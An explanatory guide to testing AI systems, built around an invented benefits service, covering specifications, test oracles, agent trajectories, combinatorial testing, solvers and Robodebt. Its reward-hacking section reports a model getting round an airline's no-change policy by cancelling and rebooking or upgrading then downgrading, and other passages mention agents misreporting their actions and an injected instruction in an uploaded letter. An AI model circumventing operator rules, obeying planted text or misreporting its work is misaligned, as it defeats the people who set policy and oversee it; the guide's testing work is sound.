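# Testing and assuring rule-based, machine-learning, generative and agentic AI systems

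## The four kinds of system and what testing them means

Testing and assuring an AI system means finding out what it does, judging whether that is good enough, and giving the people accountable for it sound reasons to release it or hold it back. Public bodies now need this for software that follows rules officials wrote, software that predicts from past records, and newer systems that write text or carry out tasks. A test that answers nearly every question about a written rule may reveal very little about a system that chooses its own next step.

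Testers commonly sort these systems into four kinds, by where their behaviour comes from. A rule-based system produces outputs by following rules that people wrote. A machine-learning model predicts a category or a number using parameters, which are numbers fitted to past data during training. A generative system produces open-ended content such as text, usually with a large language model, which builds an answer piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of writing. An agent pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, such as a database query or an online form, with some freedom over how it does so. A language model is also a machine-learning model, but testers treat the two separately because an open-ended answer has no single right value to compare it with.

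### One benefits service in four versions

Suppose a public body pays a support grant to households with an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. The service is invented, but *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) uses this rule to show how test cases follow from a written condition.

The first version is a rule checker. An applicant types in two figures, and the software reports whether the household is eligible. The two conditions and the code around them determine everything it can do.

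The second version adds a model that selects claims for review. Its developers trained it on past reviews, so it gives high scores to claims that resemble those where caseworkers found errors, and staff review the highest-scoring claims. If the model treats frequent changes of address as suspicious, it learned that pattern from the data rather than from a rule someone wrote. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model of this sort on claims for Universal Credit, a large British welfare benefit. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

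A chat assistant that explains entitlement makes the third version. People ask it things like "my partner has just started work, do we still qualify?" and it replies in sentences. The nearest public counterpart is GOV.UK Chat, an experimental assistant meant to help people find their way through more than 700,000 pages of government content, which CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) gives as an example of the new testing problem. (CDDO is the UK's Central Digital and Data Office.)

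In the fourth version, an agent gathers documents and changes records. A caseworker asks it to bring a claim up to date, and the agent decides whether to request a bank statement or query payroll data first. The UK Government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes plans for an agent that could update the address on a digital driving licence and register someone with a new doctor, which might be available across the country from late 2027.

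A real service would probably contain all four at once. The rule checker already compares savings with a threshold perfectly, so the agent would collect the figures and pass them on instead of leaving the comparison to a language model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that run agents with real users, half of which combined several models. Some teams put rule-based checks between an agent and the live system, and some used a second model to score the agent's answers and send the doubtful ones to an expert.

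Systems that combine these kinds can have faults that do not appear in any single part. For example, if the agent misreads savings of £8,400 as £4,800, the rule checker approves a household that does not qualify, even though it applies its rule correctly and passes all its tests.

### Testing, evaluation and assurance

Defence testers use "testing" for running a system under stated conditions and recording what it does, and "evaluation" for judging that record against stated criteria. Putting 200 old enquiries to the chat assistant and saving the answers is testing, and deciding that 11 misleading answers are too many is evaluation. In *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) says that it tests equipment and then evaluates the results. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, add that the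 decision to put a system into service is a separate step. The person who makes it is typically outside the test organisation and weighs the evaluation alongside need, cost and schedule. In the benefits service, this would be the senior official, who has to consider the backlog of claims as well as the 11 misleading answers.

Boban, writing for testers across the UK civil service, distinguishes testing from evaluation differently. In this framework, testing covers the whole system, including its interfaces, data flows and connections to other services, while evaluation covers the model inside it. Checking that the chat assistant's page loads under heavy traffic would be testing, and measuring the accuracy of its answers would be evaluation. Confusingly, the framework also describes testing as generating evidence and evaluation as interpreting it, which is close to the defence meaning. AI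 companies often use "evaluation" in another sense. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation, or "eval", as a test consisting of an input for the system and some logic for grading the output.

The distinction matters because contracts use these terms. A supplier that promises "evaluation" may intend to score only the model, while the buyer expects a judgement on the service. The defence usage seems safer for a mixed service, partly because it also works for the rule checker, which has no trained model to evaluate.

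Assurance is the wider work of giving people justified confidence in the system. It usually produces an assurance case, a structured argument for stated claims about a system in its intended use. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. For the benefits agent, a claim might be that it never changes a payment without a caseworker's approval. The evidence might be 500 runs on a copy of the records system in which it never did so. In the argument, the team has to explain why runs on a copy, with documents that testers chose, support a conclusion about live benefit claims. Richard and colleagues think this is the weakest part of assurance for agents, because a team can have a clear claim and plenty of evidence without a good reason for thinking the evidence supports the claim.

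That argument depends on the operating envelope, meaning the stated tasks, users, tools, data and conditions for which someone has assessed the system. If the 500 runs used only typed documents, photographs of handwritten payslips are outside the envelope.

### What a tester checks against, and how much

A specification states what the system must and must not do, precisely enough to test against. Verification checks the system against the specification, while validation checks that the system is fit for its real use. The rule checker passes verification if it handles both thresholds exactly as the specification requires, but it still fails validation if half the applicants leave joint accounts out of "savings" because the form never mentions them. Data scientists also use "validation set" to mean data they hold back from training to see how a model performs on unfamiliar cases. A good score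 on that data is weak evidence that reviewers can use the model's list.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. For the rule checker, it is the rule itself, which leaves no room for dispute: an income of exactly £20,000 is not below £20,000. For the review model, it is what a caseworker found on examining the claim, so an unexamined claim has no oracle yet. For the chat assistant, an experienced benefits adviser can judge the answers. Another model can do this more cheaply, but both models might make the same mistake.

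Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without knowing the set. Boban suggests using the percentage of rules that ran at least once for a rule-based system, and the share of listed scenarios or edge cases tested for a model. In the benefits example, a single applicant with £15,000 of income and £1,000 of savings makes both conditions run, so rule coverage is 100% even though no test has produced a refusal.

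An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of its steps, tool calls and results in one run. Anthropic distinguishes this from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the benefits agent could report that it had updated a record when it never saved the change. It could also save the right figure after opening a neighbour's file by mistake, and a tester would find that fault only by checking the trajectory.

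### How the four compare

The versions of the benefits service differ on five points that shape the testing.

| | Rule checker | Review model | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | Rules that people wrote | Parameters fitted to past claims | Text that a language model generates | Steps and tools that the agent chooses |
| Repeatability | Same input, same result | Usually the same score until someone retrains it | Wording varies between runs, and sometimes substance | The whole path can vary, and early differences carry forward |
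| Form of the specification | Exact conditions and boundaries | Target error rates, overall and by group | Criteria for a good answer, plus things it must never tell people | A required end state, plus limits on steps, tools and permissions |
| What counts as a failure | One wrong result | Too many errors, or errors that fall mostly on one group | A false, misleading or harmful answer | A wrong end state, or a forbidden step on the way to a right one |
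| What changes after release | The law, and then the rules | The mix of claimants; the model, on retraining | Users' questions, source pages, the supplier's model | All that changes for the assistant, plus tools, connected systems and the agent's own memory |

General statements about the repeatability of AI systems can mislead. CDDO describes AI systems as behaving "in probabilistic ways", but this is true of the review model only in a limited sense. Once trained, the model normally gives the same claim the same score every time. The score may still be wrong, and testers can't find that out by re-running the model. They do need to re-run the chat assistant to see how much its answers vary. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that language models vary from run to run even under settings that users expect to make them deterministic. In an agent, each step becomes the starting point for the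 next, so a small early difference can lead to a completely different run.

The last row of the table covers drift, which is change over time in the inputs, the system or its surroundings that makes earlier test results less informative. Most software teams retest when they release a new version, such as after rewriting a rule or retraining a model. Drift can happen without a release, so it doesn't prompt a retest. For example, a recession can change who applies for the grant, and an agent that keeps notes from earlier cases can behave differently in March than it did in January.

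### Where the division comes from, and where it is crude

The four-way division comes from the UK Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of testers in British public bodies, and is meant to help teams choose which tests to run. The community held a workshop in March 2025 and published a beta version of its framework that June, according to CDDO. Boban, who chairs the community, is the named author, and reviewers came from the Home Office, the DWP and NHS England, among others. Testers at the NHS Business Services Authority are considering basing their own framework on the division, according to NHSBSA's *Testing AI*.

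It fits agents worst. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. In one case close to the benefits example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and has freedom only inside each task. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sealed-off environment. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. These figures date from April to November 2025, so the exact shares may well have changed, and the sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts. If the benefits agent always gathers documents, then extracts figures, then updates the record, a tester can test that order as a written rule and use the harder methods for what happens inside each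 step.

The line between chat assistants and agents is no clearer. Anthropic describes conversational agents that use tools and take actions in the middle of a conversation. If the benefits assistant is given permission to correct a phone number, it becomes an agent, although the page looks the same to the claimant. Canada draws the line at this ability to act, so its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for governance beyond the country's guidance on generative AI. Richard and colleagues exclude rule-based systems and classical machine learning from their study of agents, much as the British division would suggest. But they exclude generative systems only if they answer a single prompt and retain nothing, so an assistant with a memory would count as an agent.

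To count as an agent, a system must choose its actions, not just carry them out. Robotic process automation, for which NHSBSA is developing a separate test framework, is software that follows a script to click and type in other programs. It may alter thousands of records a day, but every action comes from instructions that a person wrote. Agents vary in how much they can choose, and the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum background* places them on a spectrum of autonomy, within permissions that people define.

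The labels therefore work better for the parts of a service than for the whole. In the benefits service, the eligibility rule needs the tests for a rule-based system wherever it runs, even when an agent calls it. The agent needs tests of the choices it is free to make. The connection between them, where £8,400 became £4,800, also needs testing.

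## Writing down what the system must and must not do

Before anyone can test the benefits service, its team has to write down what each part should do, and each of the four versions needs a different kind of document. The rule checker needs only a decision table that lists the result for every combination of the two conditions.

| Income below £20,000? | Savings below £5,000? | Result |
|---|---|---|
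| Yes | Yes | Eligible |
| Yes | No | Not eligible |
| No | Yes | Not eligible |
| No | No | Not eligible |

A tester can turn each row into a test, and blank or nonsensical entries need a row of their own. Defining the column headings is harder. A policy official or a lawyer has to settle whether "income" means pay before or after tax, over what period, and whose savings count.

The team can't write such a table for the review model, because nobody knows in advance which claims contain errors. Instead, it specifies how often the model may be wrong, with separate limits for flagging a correct claim and for missing a faulty one. It should set these limits for each group of claimants, since an overall figure can hide differences between groups. Suppose the model may flag at most 10% of correct claims, and the test data contain 9,000 correct claims from people of working age and 1,000 from pensioners.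 If the model flags 720 of the working-age claims (8%) and 280 of the pensioners' claims (28%), it has flagged 1,000 out of 10,000 and meets the overall limit. A 10% limit for each listed group would have shown that the model fails for pensioners.

The chat assistant can word a correct answer in many ways, so Badagi, Sen and colleagues argue in *AI Assurance* (2026) for judging an answer's meaning instead of matching its text. The usual tool is a scoring rubric. For the question about a partner who has just started work, the rubric might give one point each for explaining that the household's joint income counts, stating the £20,000 limit and telling the person to report the change. The rubric also needs a list of forbidden content. An answer that promises the household will qualify, or advises waiting before reporting the new job, fails however many points it earned.

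Badagi and colleagues, who work at a software consultancy, also call prompts, the standing written instructions that developers give a language model, "behavioural specifications". They sensibly want teams to keep every version and retest after each change. But a specification should also let testers judge whether the system complied, and a prompt only guides the model. For example, "Answer helpfully and accurately" may improve the assistant's replies, but it gives a tester no way to decide whether a particular reply complied.

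For the agent, the specification has to describe acceptable trajectories. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, write a trajectory formally as τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T)). At each step t, s is the state of the system and its surroundings, a is the action the agent takes, and m holds notes such as the time, the tool and the source of the evidence. Listing the acceptable sequences one by one is hopeless. If the agent could choose among ten actions at each of eight steps, there would be 100 million possible sequences of actions, before counting what the documents contain. The team therefore writes conditions that every acceptable run must meet. For bringing a claim up to date, they might be:

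- Required steps: match each document to the claimant before reading figures from it, send the figures to the rule checker, and show a caseworker the old and new values before saving.
- Forbidden steps: opening another household's file, or changing bank details.
- Stopping points: hand the case to a caseworker if a document is illegible, if two sources differ by more than £50, or if the change would alter a payment.

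The agent can still gather the documents in any order. The stopping points are probably the hardest part to get right, because if the agent stops too rarely, it makes decisions that a person should make, and if it stops too often, caseworkers click "approve" without reading.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the ability to perform a "required function" under stated conditions for a stated time. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, trace how the meaning of "required function" has widened. For conventional AI, it means accurate and stable predictions. For generative AI, it includes being safe and "contextually appropriate", and for agents it also covers goal alignment and safe adaptation. Two testers could easily disagree about what is appropriate in context, even if they would count the same number of prediction errors.

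### The test oracle problem

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable oracle. A bad oracle can reject valid behaviour or overlook a defect, as *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for an agent as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of behaviours is acceptable where ordinary software would have one expected output. What is acceptable can also depend on who is asking. A caseworker may want the regulation number, while a claimant needs to know which form to fill in. A check has to accept both replies but reject one that wrongly gives the savings limit as £6,000.

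*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of problem reports about agents, concludes that an oracle cannot rely on the final response alone, especially when an agent fails silently or makes up an account of what it did. It proposes comparing the agent's claims with the recorded steps. An agent can also record the right result after a faulty step, such as reading income from last year's payslip when the figure happens not to have changed. Scoring the steps is a large subject that belongs with the testing of agents.

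### Why one test can stand for many, and when it can't

Testers can almost never try every input, so they divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups whose members should all produce the same kind of behaviour, and test one member of each. Counting in pence, there are 2,000,000 incomes below £20,000 and 500,000 savings figures below £5,000. A single test can represent all trillion eligible combinations, with a few more tests at the boundaries. Generalising from one test is safe here because the code only compares each figure with a threshold. Incomes of £12,000 and £15,000 take the same path through the program, which a tester can confirm by reading the code.

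Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to change two claimants' addresses. The High Court judgment *TP & AR v SS for Work & Pensions* (Lewis, 2018) shows how much could depend on such a change under the British rules of the time. Mr R, a disabled man, moved from Middlesbrough to Hartlepool in July 2017. Because he had moved to a different local authority's area, he had to claim Universal Credit to get help with his rent, and he lost the disability premiums that came with his older benefits. He received £636.58 a month, £178.11 less than under the old system. Someone who moved within Hartlepool would have lost nothing.

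Both changes replace one address with another, using the same tool and fields. A tester who sorted the agent's work by type of change would put them in one class and might well test only the move within Hartlepool. Richard and colleagues describe a military equivalent, in which an agent proposes reassigning two units. The first is a maintenance unit, which would move between support areas. The second screens the main force, and moving it an hour before that force commits would leave the main force exposed.

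A team that knows about the boundary should add a class for moves across it. In a rule-based system, a tester would find the boundary in the written rules. But the agent's team might never see it, because the condition could be in another department's software or in a regulation that nobody thought relevant to updating addresses.

Even with the right classes, one run is a poor guide to the next. When two claimants move across the same boundary, the agent might find a tenancy agreement for one and stop to ask a caseworker, but find an old letter for the other, take the postcode from it and save the record. Early differences carry forward, and Richard and colleagues also point out that an agent can choose among several plans and that its tools may return different material. They suggest defining and sampling classes of permissible trajectories, which is why the agent's specification above consists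 of conditions on the whole run. Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for how many runs are enough, and that teams rely on project-specific judgements.

### Eight assumptions behind established testing

The failure of equivalence classes is one of eight problems that Richard and colleagues identified by asking what established testing methods assume. They collected 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if its description showed what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system, keeping only assumptions that the description stated or directly implied. A dozen interviews in July and August 2026 added context. The resulting eight assumptions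 fall into four clusters: specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability.

Specifiability is whether testers can describe the system well enough beforehand to derive tests from the description. It assumes that behaviour is bounded and divides into classes, and the address changes show how that assumption fails. Testers also assume that they can specify the inputs, but an agent finds some of its own inputs while it runs, and text that it retrieves can act as an instruction. A letter that a claimant uploads might contain the words "treat this income as verified" and still pass every check on file type and length. Experiments also become harder to interpret. If testers supply blurred payslips and the agent responds by querying payroll data, both the document quality and the source of the figures have changed, and testers can't easily tell which one affected the result.

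The last assumption in this group is that the connected systems are fixed before release, but agents can acquire tools afterwards. An agent's tools determine what it can change as well as what it can reach. If someone connects the benefits agent to council tax records in June, the April tests will have been run on an agent with less reach and authority.

Stability concerns whether a result continues to hold. To turn 500 runs into a success rate with a margin of error, testers assume that the runs are independent draws from a stable process. Within an agent's run, each step depends on the one before, and memory can carry an error from one run to the next. Errors then cluster, and the usual calculation gives a margin that is too narrow.

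Teams also assume that evidence stays current until someone declares a change to the system, which is untrue when an agent's memory drifts. Freezing the memory would keep the evidence valid, but the memory is useful because it can change. The third stability assumption is that the objective stays fixed, but agents break a goal into smaller ones and reorder them as circumstances change. If the benefits agent is told to clear a backlog, it might move simple claims to the front because urgent payments depend on them, or because it has taken "clear" to mean "close as many as possible". The queue would look the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of this kind of drift, but no standard one.

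Composability is the assumption that tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole. Designers specify the interface between ordinary components in advance, but the interface between two agents is text that one writes during the run and the other interprets. Two agents can each do their own job properly but rely on different dates or figures, so the fault appears only when someone combines their work. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker combined the models to cause harm, so the figure can't be applied to a cooperative team of agents, but the experiment does show that passing tests separately is weak evidence about passing them together.

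The last assumption, supervisability, is that a person can act as a control because they understand what the system is doing and have the authority and time to intervene. Every stopping point in the benefits agent's specification depends on this assumption. Speed and volume weaken it, as does reliability, since people pay less attention to a system that is usually right. Approval rates are a poor measure of supervision because they rise both when the agent improves and when caseworkers stop checking. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend recording how often people reject a proposal, and why.

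The study has considerable limits. Public documents leave out classified programmes and much of the informal skill of test teams, which may already deal with some of these problems. The researchers drew interviewees from their own contacts, ran no experiments, and mostly inferred the strain on each method by comparing its description with the properties of agents. The study concerns military command, where an enemy tries to deceive the system, while a benefits office faces the milder problem of fraud. But memory, tool use and chains of dependent steps work the same way in both settings, so most of the analysis probably transfers. The study also suggests narrower claims that testing could still support, which matter most when deciding whether to release a system.

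### Five mismatches in a wider literature

Mirto and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis by reviewing academic research. They searched five databases for work from January 2019 to March 2026, screened 4,767 records and kept 262 papers, including a few found by other routes. They describe five mismatches between classical testing and agents. The last column of the table below roughly matches each mismatch to the assumptions of Richard and colleagues.

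| Mismatch | What classical testing assumes | What happens with agents | Nearest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Repeating a test gives the same or an equivalent result | The same start can lead to different trajectories | Repeatable behaviour |
| Decomposition | Tests of components and their known interactions support claims about the whole | Failures arise from how planning, memory, tools and people combine | Composability |
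| Specification | Requirements are explicit properties of inputs and outputs | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context | Bounded behaviour |
| Environment | Stable test set-ups can represent operating conditions | Outside services, data and human responses keep changing | Known inputs, fixed connections |
| Temporal | Teams establish correctness before release | Memory, updates and new working practices change behaviour | Current evidence |

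The table has no separate rows for shifting objectives or human supervision, so the longer list is the better checklist for an agent that works under a caseworker.

The second column is somewhat exaggerated, as Mirto and colleagues acknowledge, because it describes a simplified form of testing that concentrates on components. Mature assurance practice has never treated passed component tests as automatic proof that the whole system works. Engineers who validate machinery together with its control software already deal with timing, stale data and a changing environment, and testing researchers have long worked on distributed software whose behaviour varies between runs. A test team with that background has less to relearn than the table implies.

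The review also classified the 262 papers by main subject. Behaviour, such as whether an agent chooses suitable actions and completes its task, was the subject of 105 papers. Only 14 were about validity over time, meaning whether earlier evidence still holds after something has changed. The rest covered safety (61), interaction among several agents (47) and regulation (35). Half of the 14 date from before 2025, when the whole field had 53 papers, so work on validity over time has continued at a low level while work on behaviour has multiplied. Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contributed a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of scored tasks, and none contributed an assurance case.

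One reviewer did all the screening, so we don't know how much another person's selection would have differed. A second reviewer independently labelled the 262 papers and agreed on the main topic of 226. The counts don't measure quality, and 14 good papers might be enough. Still, a public body will find plenty of ways to score an agent but much less help in deciding whether an old score still applies.

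### Reward hacking

A specification can be precise and still describe the wrong thing. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. The term comes from training, where "reward" is the score that developers use to steer a model's behaviour. If they rewarded the benefits agent for each claim it closed, it could learn to close difficult claims without resolving them. The fault would be in the specification, where the developers wrote "closed" but meant "correctly settled". Mirto and colleagues discuss this problem as specification gaming, in which an agent appears safe while exploiting loopholes in a vaguely worded objective.

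Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's earlier models, exploited loopholes in a policy during Anthropic's testing. In a simulated airline's customer service, the policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the model was expected to refuse them. The model found two ways round this. It cancelled a booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification. Passengers could also change cabin class, so it upgraded the ticket, changed the flight under the rules for the higher class, and in some runs downgraded the ticket again. Its written reasoning suggested sympathy for customers in distress, such as one who had to rebook after a death in the family.

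The model exploited the airline's policy, but this was not strictly reward hacking, because it lost marks for doing so. The specification had the same flaw, however, since the policy prohibited a method, modification, when the airline wanted to prevent an outcome. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to say that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification.

Anthropic corrected several errors in the test's airline tasks and their grading, including the treatment of these loopholes. The model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and that of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 70% to 77.4%. The corrections revealed a gap of about ten points between two models that the original test had scored as equal. Anthropic's technical report treats the episode as a gap between the letter and the spirit of an instruction, while its launch announcement, quoted in thezvi's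 *Claude Opus 4.5*, says that the test "technically" counted a failure because nobody had anticipated that way of helping.

The benefits agent could find a similar route. If its specification forbids it to "edit a payment amount", it might close the claim and open a new one at a different rate. A better specification would forbid any sequence of actions that leaves a household with a different payment, unless a caseworker has approved the new figure. A tester can check this by comparing payments before and after each run, without guessing which route the agent might take.

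### Is ordinary software any different?

Ordinary software is underspecified too, as experienced testers may point out. The application form that failed to mention joint accounts caused trouble without any AI. The rule that cost Mr R £178.11 a month was exact, and a program could have applied it without error. CPAG's *TP and AR v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* records that the High Court nevertheless found the lack of protection for severely disabled claimants in his position unlawful. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling, according to The Independent's *Government loses court appeal over short-changing disabled benefit claimants*. The rules later changed, and the Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v MJ* (2025) concerns a claimant who received a transitional payment of £285 a month.

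The oracle problem is just as familiar. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains that older test-generation tools, such as EvoSuite, record what a program currently does and treat that as correct. Language models tend to do the same. In one experiment it describes, models wrote tests from faulty code and the tests treated its faults as correct, which cut the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. If a programmer had typed "£20,000 or less" into the rule checker by mistake, a test generated from the code would treat that condition as correct.

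Much of the difference is therefore one of degree. Mirto and colleagues accept that agents largely share their dependence on a changing environment with software that controls physical equipment. They name three properties that are new or much worse in agents. First, nobody can list all the acceptable trajectories, so any oracle is partial. Second, instructions and tool descriptions in everyday language serve as contracts between the parts, and their meaning can change without anyone noticing. Third, memory makes behaviour depend on history, so an agent can gradually change within a single deployment.

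Rule-based systems and agents also differ in kind, because gaps in their rules are filled at different times. A programmer who notices that the rules don't mention joint accounts either asks what to do or makes a choice, then writes the answer into the code. Even a bad choice will apply to every household, and a tester can find it before release. An agent that meets the same gap makes its choice during a live claim, and may choose differently for the next household. The benefits team can add a stopping point that tells the agent to ask a caseworker whenever the rules don't settle a question. The agent will follow it only when it detects that a question is open, so the tests need to include cases where the gap is easy to miss.

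## Testing a rule-based system

The rule checker is the only one of the four versions whose tests follow almost mechanically from its specification. The tester turns each row of its decision table into an applicant with specific figures. They also add cases at the two thresholds, where misreading "below" would cause an error, and some entries that aren't usable figures.

| Test | Income | Savings | Expected result | A mistake it would expose |
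|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £15,000 | £1,000 | Eligible | The program refuses everyone |
| 2 | £15,000 | £9,000 | Not eligible | The program ignores savings |
| 3 | £30,000 | £1,000 | Not eligible | The program ignores income |
| 4 | £30,000 | £9,000 | Not eligible | The program accepts people who fail both conditions |
| 5 | £20,000 | £1,000 | Not eligible | "£20,000 or less" in place of "below £20,000" |
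| 6 | £19,999.99 | £1,000 | Eligible | Rounding to whole pounds before comparing |
| 7 | £15,000 | £5,000 | Not eligible | "£5,000 or less" in place of "below £5,000" |
| 8 | £15,000 | £4,999.99 | Eligible | Rounding, again |
| 9 | Blank | £1,000 | Ask for the figure | The program reads a blank as zero and pays |
| 10 | "20k" | £1,000 | Ask for the figure | The program reads the entry as £20 and pays |

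The rule doesn't give the expected results for tests 9 and 10, so someone has to decide them. Negative numbers are harder because an income of −£500 could be a typing error or a self-employed applicant's loss. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* tells testers to include invalid inputs and to confirm that fallback rules, which take over when the ordinary rules can't be applied, trigger appropriately. Confirming that a fallback triggers appropriately doesn't show whether it treats people fairly.

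### Choosing among combinations

Running all four rows of the table is easy, but a rule with more conditions needs a method for choosing tests. Engineers of safety-critical software often use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For every condition, it requires two tests that differ only in that condition and give different results, which shows that the condition affects the outcome by itself.

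Three tests are enough for the grant. One applicant meets both conditions, one fails only on income, and one fails only on savings. Comparing the eligible applicant with each of the others shows the effect of one condition at a time. An applicant who fails both adds nothing to this comparison, because correcting only one figure would still lead to a refusal.

Testing the fourth row can still catch a fault, though. There are 16 ways to assign "eligible" or "not eligible" to four rows, and the other three tests rule out 14 of them. One of the remaining two is the correct rule, and the other also pays people who fail both conditions, a mistake that test 4 would expose.

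The reduction in tests becomes worthwhile as rules gain conditions. If the grant had ten yes/no conditions, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. But if applicants must meet all ten, MC/DC needs only 11 tests: one applicant who meets every condition, and ten who each fail a different one.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number further by covering every combination of a few conditions at a time. The six tests below cover all pairs, which means that all four combinations of yes (Y) and no (N) appear in the columns for any two of the conditions A to J.

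| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N |
| 2 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | N |
| 3 | Y | Y | Y | N | N | N | Y | Y | Y | N |
| 4 | Y | N | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y |
| 5 | N | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y |
| 6 | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | Y |

The construction sets each condition to "yes" in exactly three of tests 2 to 6, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two conditions are therefore both "yes" in at least one test, since three plus three is more than five. Each is also "yes" in at least one test where the other is "no". Both are "no" in test 1. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so the method works for up to ten conditions.

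Evidence from real software supports testing small combinations of factors. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that one factor or two interacting factors trigger most software failures, and that it has never seen a failure that needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) plotted this pattern for medical devices, a browser, a web server and a NASA database. Tests of all three-way combinations found roughly 90% of the bugs in each, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. Thirteen tests are enough to cover every three-way combination of ten yes/no conditions.

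Six tests can cover at most six of the eight combinations of any three conditions, so a set that covers only pairs always misses some faults that depend on three conditions. Suppose A means that the applicant has a partner, B that they have a child and C that they rent their home. No test above has "yes" for A and B with "no" for C, so the tests would miss a fault that affects only couples with children who own their home.

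Pairwise tests work even less well for long eligibility rules. If applicants must meet all ten conditions, the program should refuse everyone in the table, so a program that refused everybody would pass. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout gives one eligible applicant, but the other five fail six conditions each, so a program that ignored one condition would still refuse them. That fault appears only when an applicant meets the other nine conditions but fails the ignored one, so it depends on all ten values at once, well beyond NIST's six. The 11 MC/DC tests are better for these rules. Pairwise tests are more useful for details that affect processing in other ways, such as the payment method, the browser and the language of the form.

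### Proving that the rules fit together

A solver can check a whole rule set without sampling it. This is a program that takes a list of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Suppose the policy team writes four rules:

1. Income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000: eligible.
2. Income above £20,000: not eligible.
3. Savings of £5,000 or more: not eligible.
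4. A disabled child, income below £25,000 and savings below £5,000: eligible.

To look for gaps, a tester asks the solver for a household that no rule covers, such as one with an income of exactly £20,000, savings of £1,000 and no disabled child. To look for contradictions, the tester asks for a household that one rule accepts and another refuses. One example is a family with a disabled child, an income of £22,000 and savings of £1,000, which rule 4 accepts and rule 2 refuses.

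The team can fix both faults by changing rule 2 to "Income of £20,000 or more: not eligible, unless rule 4 applies". The solver now finds no household for either question, which proves that the rules give exactly one decision for every possible pair of figures. A reader can also check this by hand. If savings are £5,000 or more, rule 3 makes the household ineligible, and neither rule 1 nor rule 4 can make it eligible. If savings are lower and income is below £20,000, rule 1 makes the household eligible, and neither rule 2 nor rule 3 applies. If savings are lower and income is £20,000 or more, exactly one of rules 2 and 4 applies.

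This proof covers only the rules as the team wrote them. If someone had typed £2,000 instead of £20,000 throughout, the rules would still have no gaps or contradictions. The proof also does not show whether the program implements the rules, whether "income" in the database means what it means in the law, or what happens when a figure is missing. Proofs about learned systems are harder because there are no written rules to give the solver.

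### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt, to pursue people who had received social security payments. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, describes its method. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. The scheme treated anyone who could not explain a discrepancy as owing a debt.

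Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then claimed benefit for the second half and truthfully reported no earnings. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the income comes to A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit.

This system would have passed verification, because it did the division and the comparison correctly. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined the business rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. The report also describes Mr S, a casual security guard who confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct. He received a debt of A$3,777.43, which fell to zero after he updated his employment income.

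Validation would have meant checking a sample of debts against payslips or bank records. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high, and Glenn suggested testing a sizeable sample that included people who had never replied. Considering who claims benefits might have been enough to reveal the problem. Averaging assumes steady earnings, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains, but students are unlikely to have them because their academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

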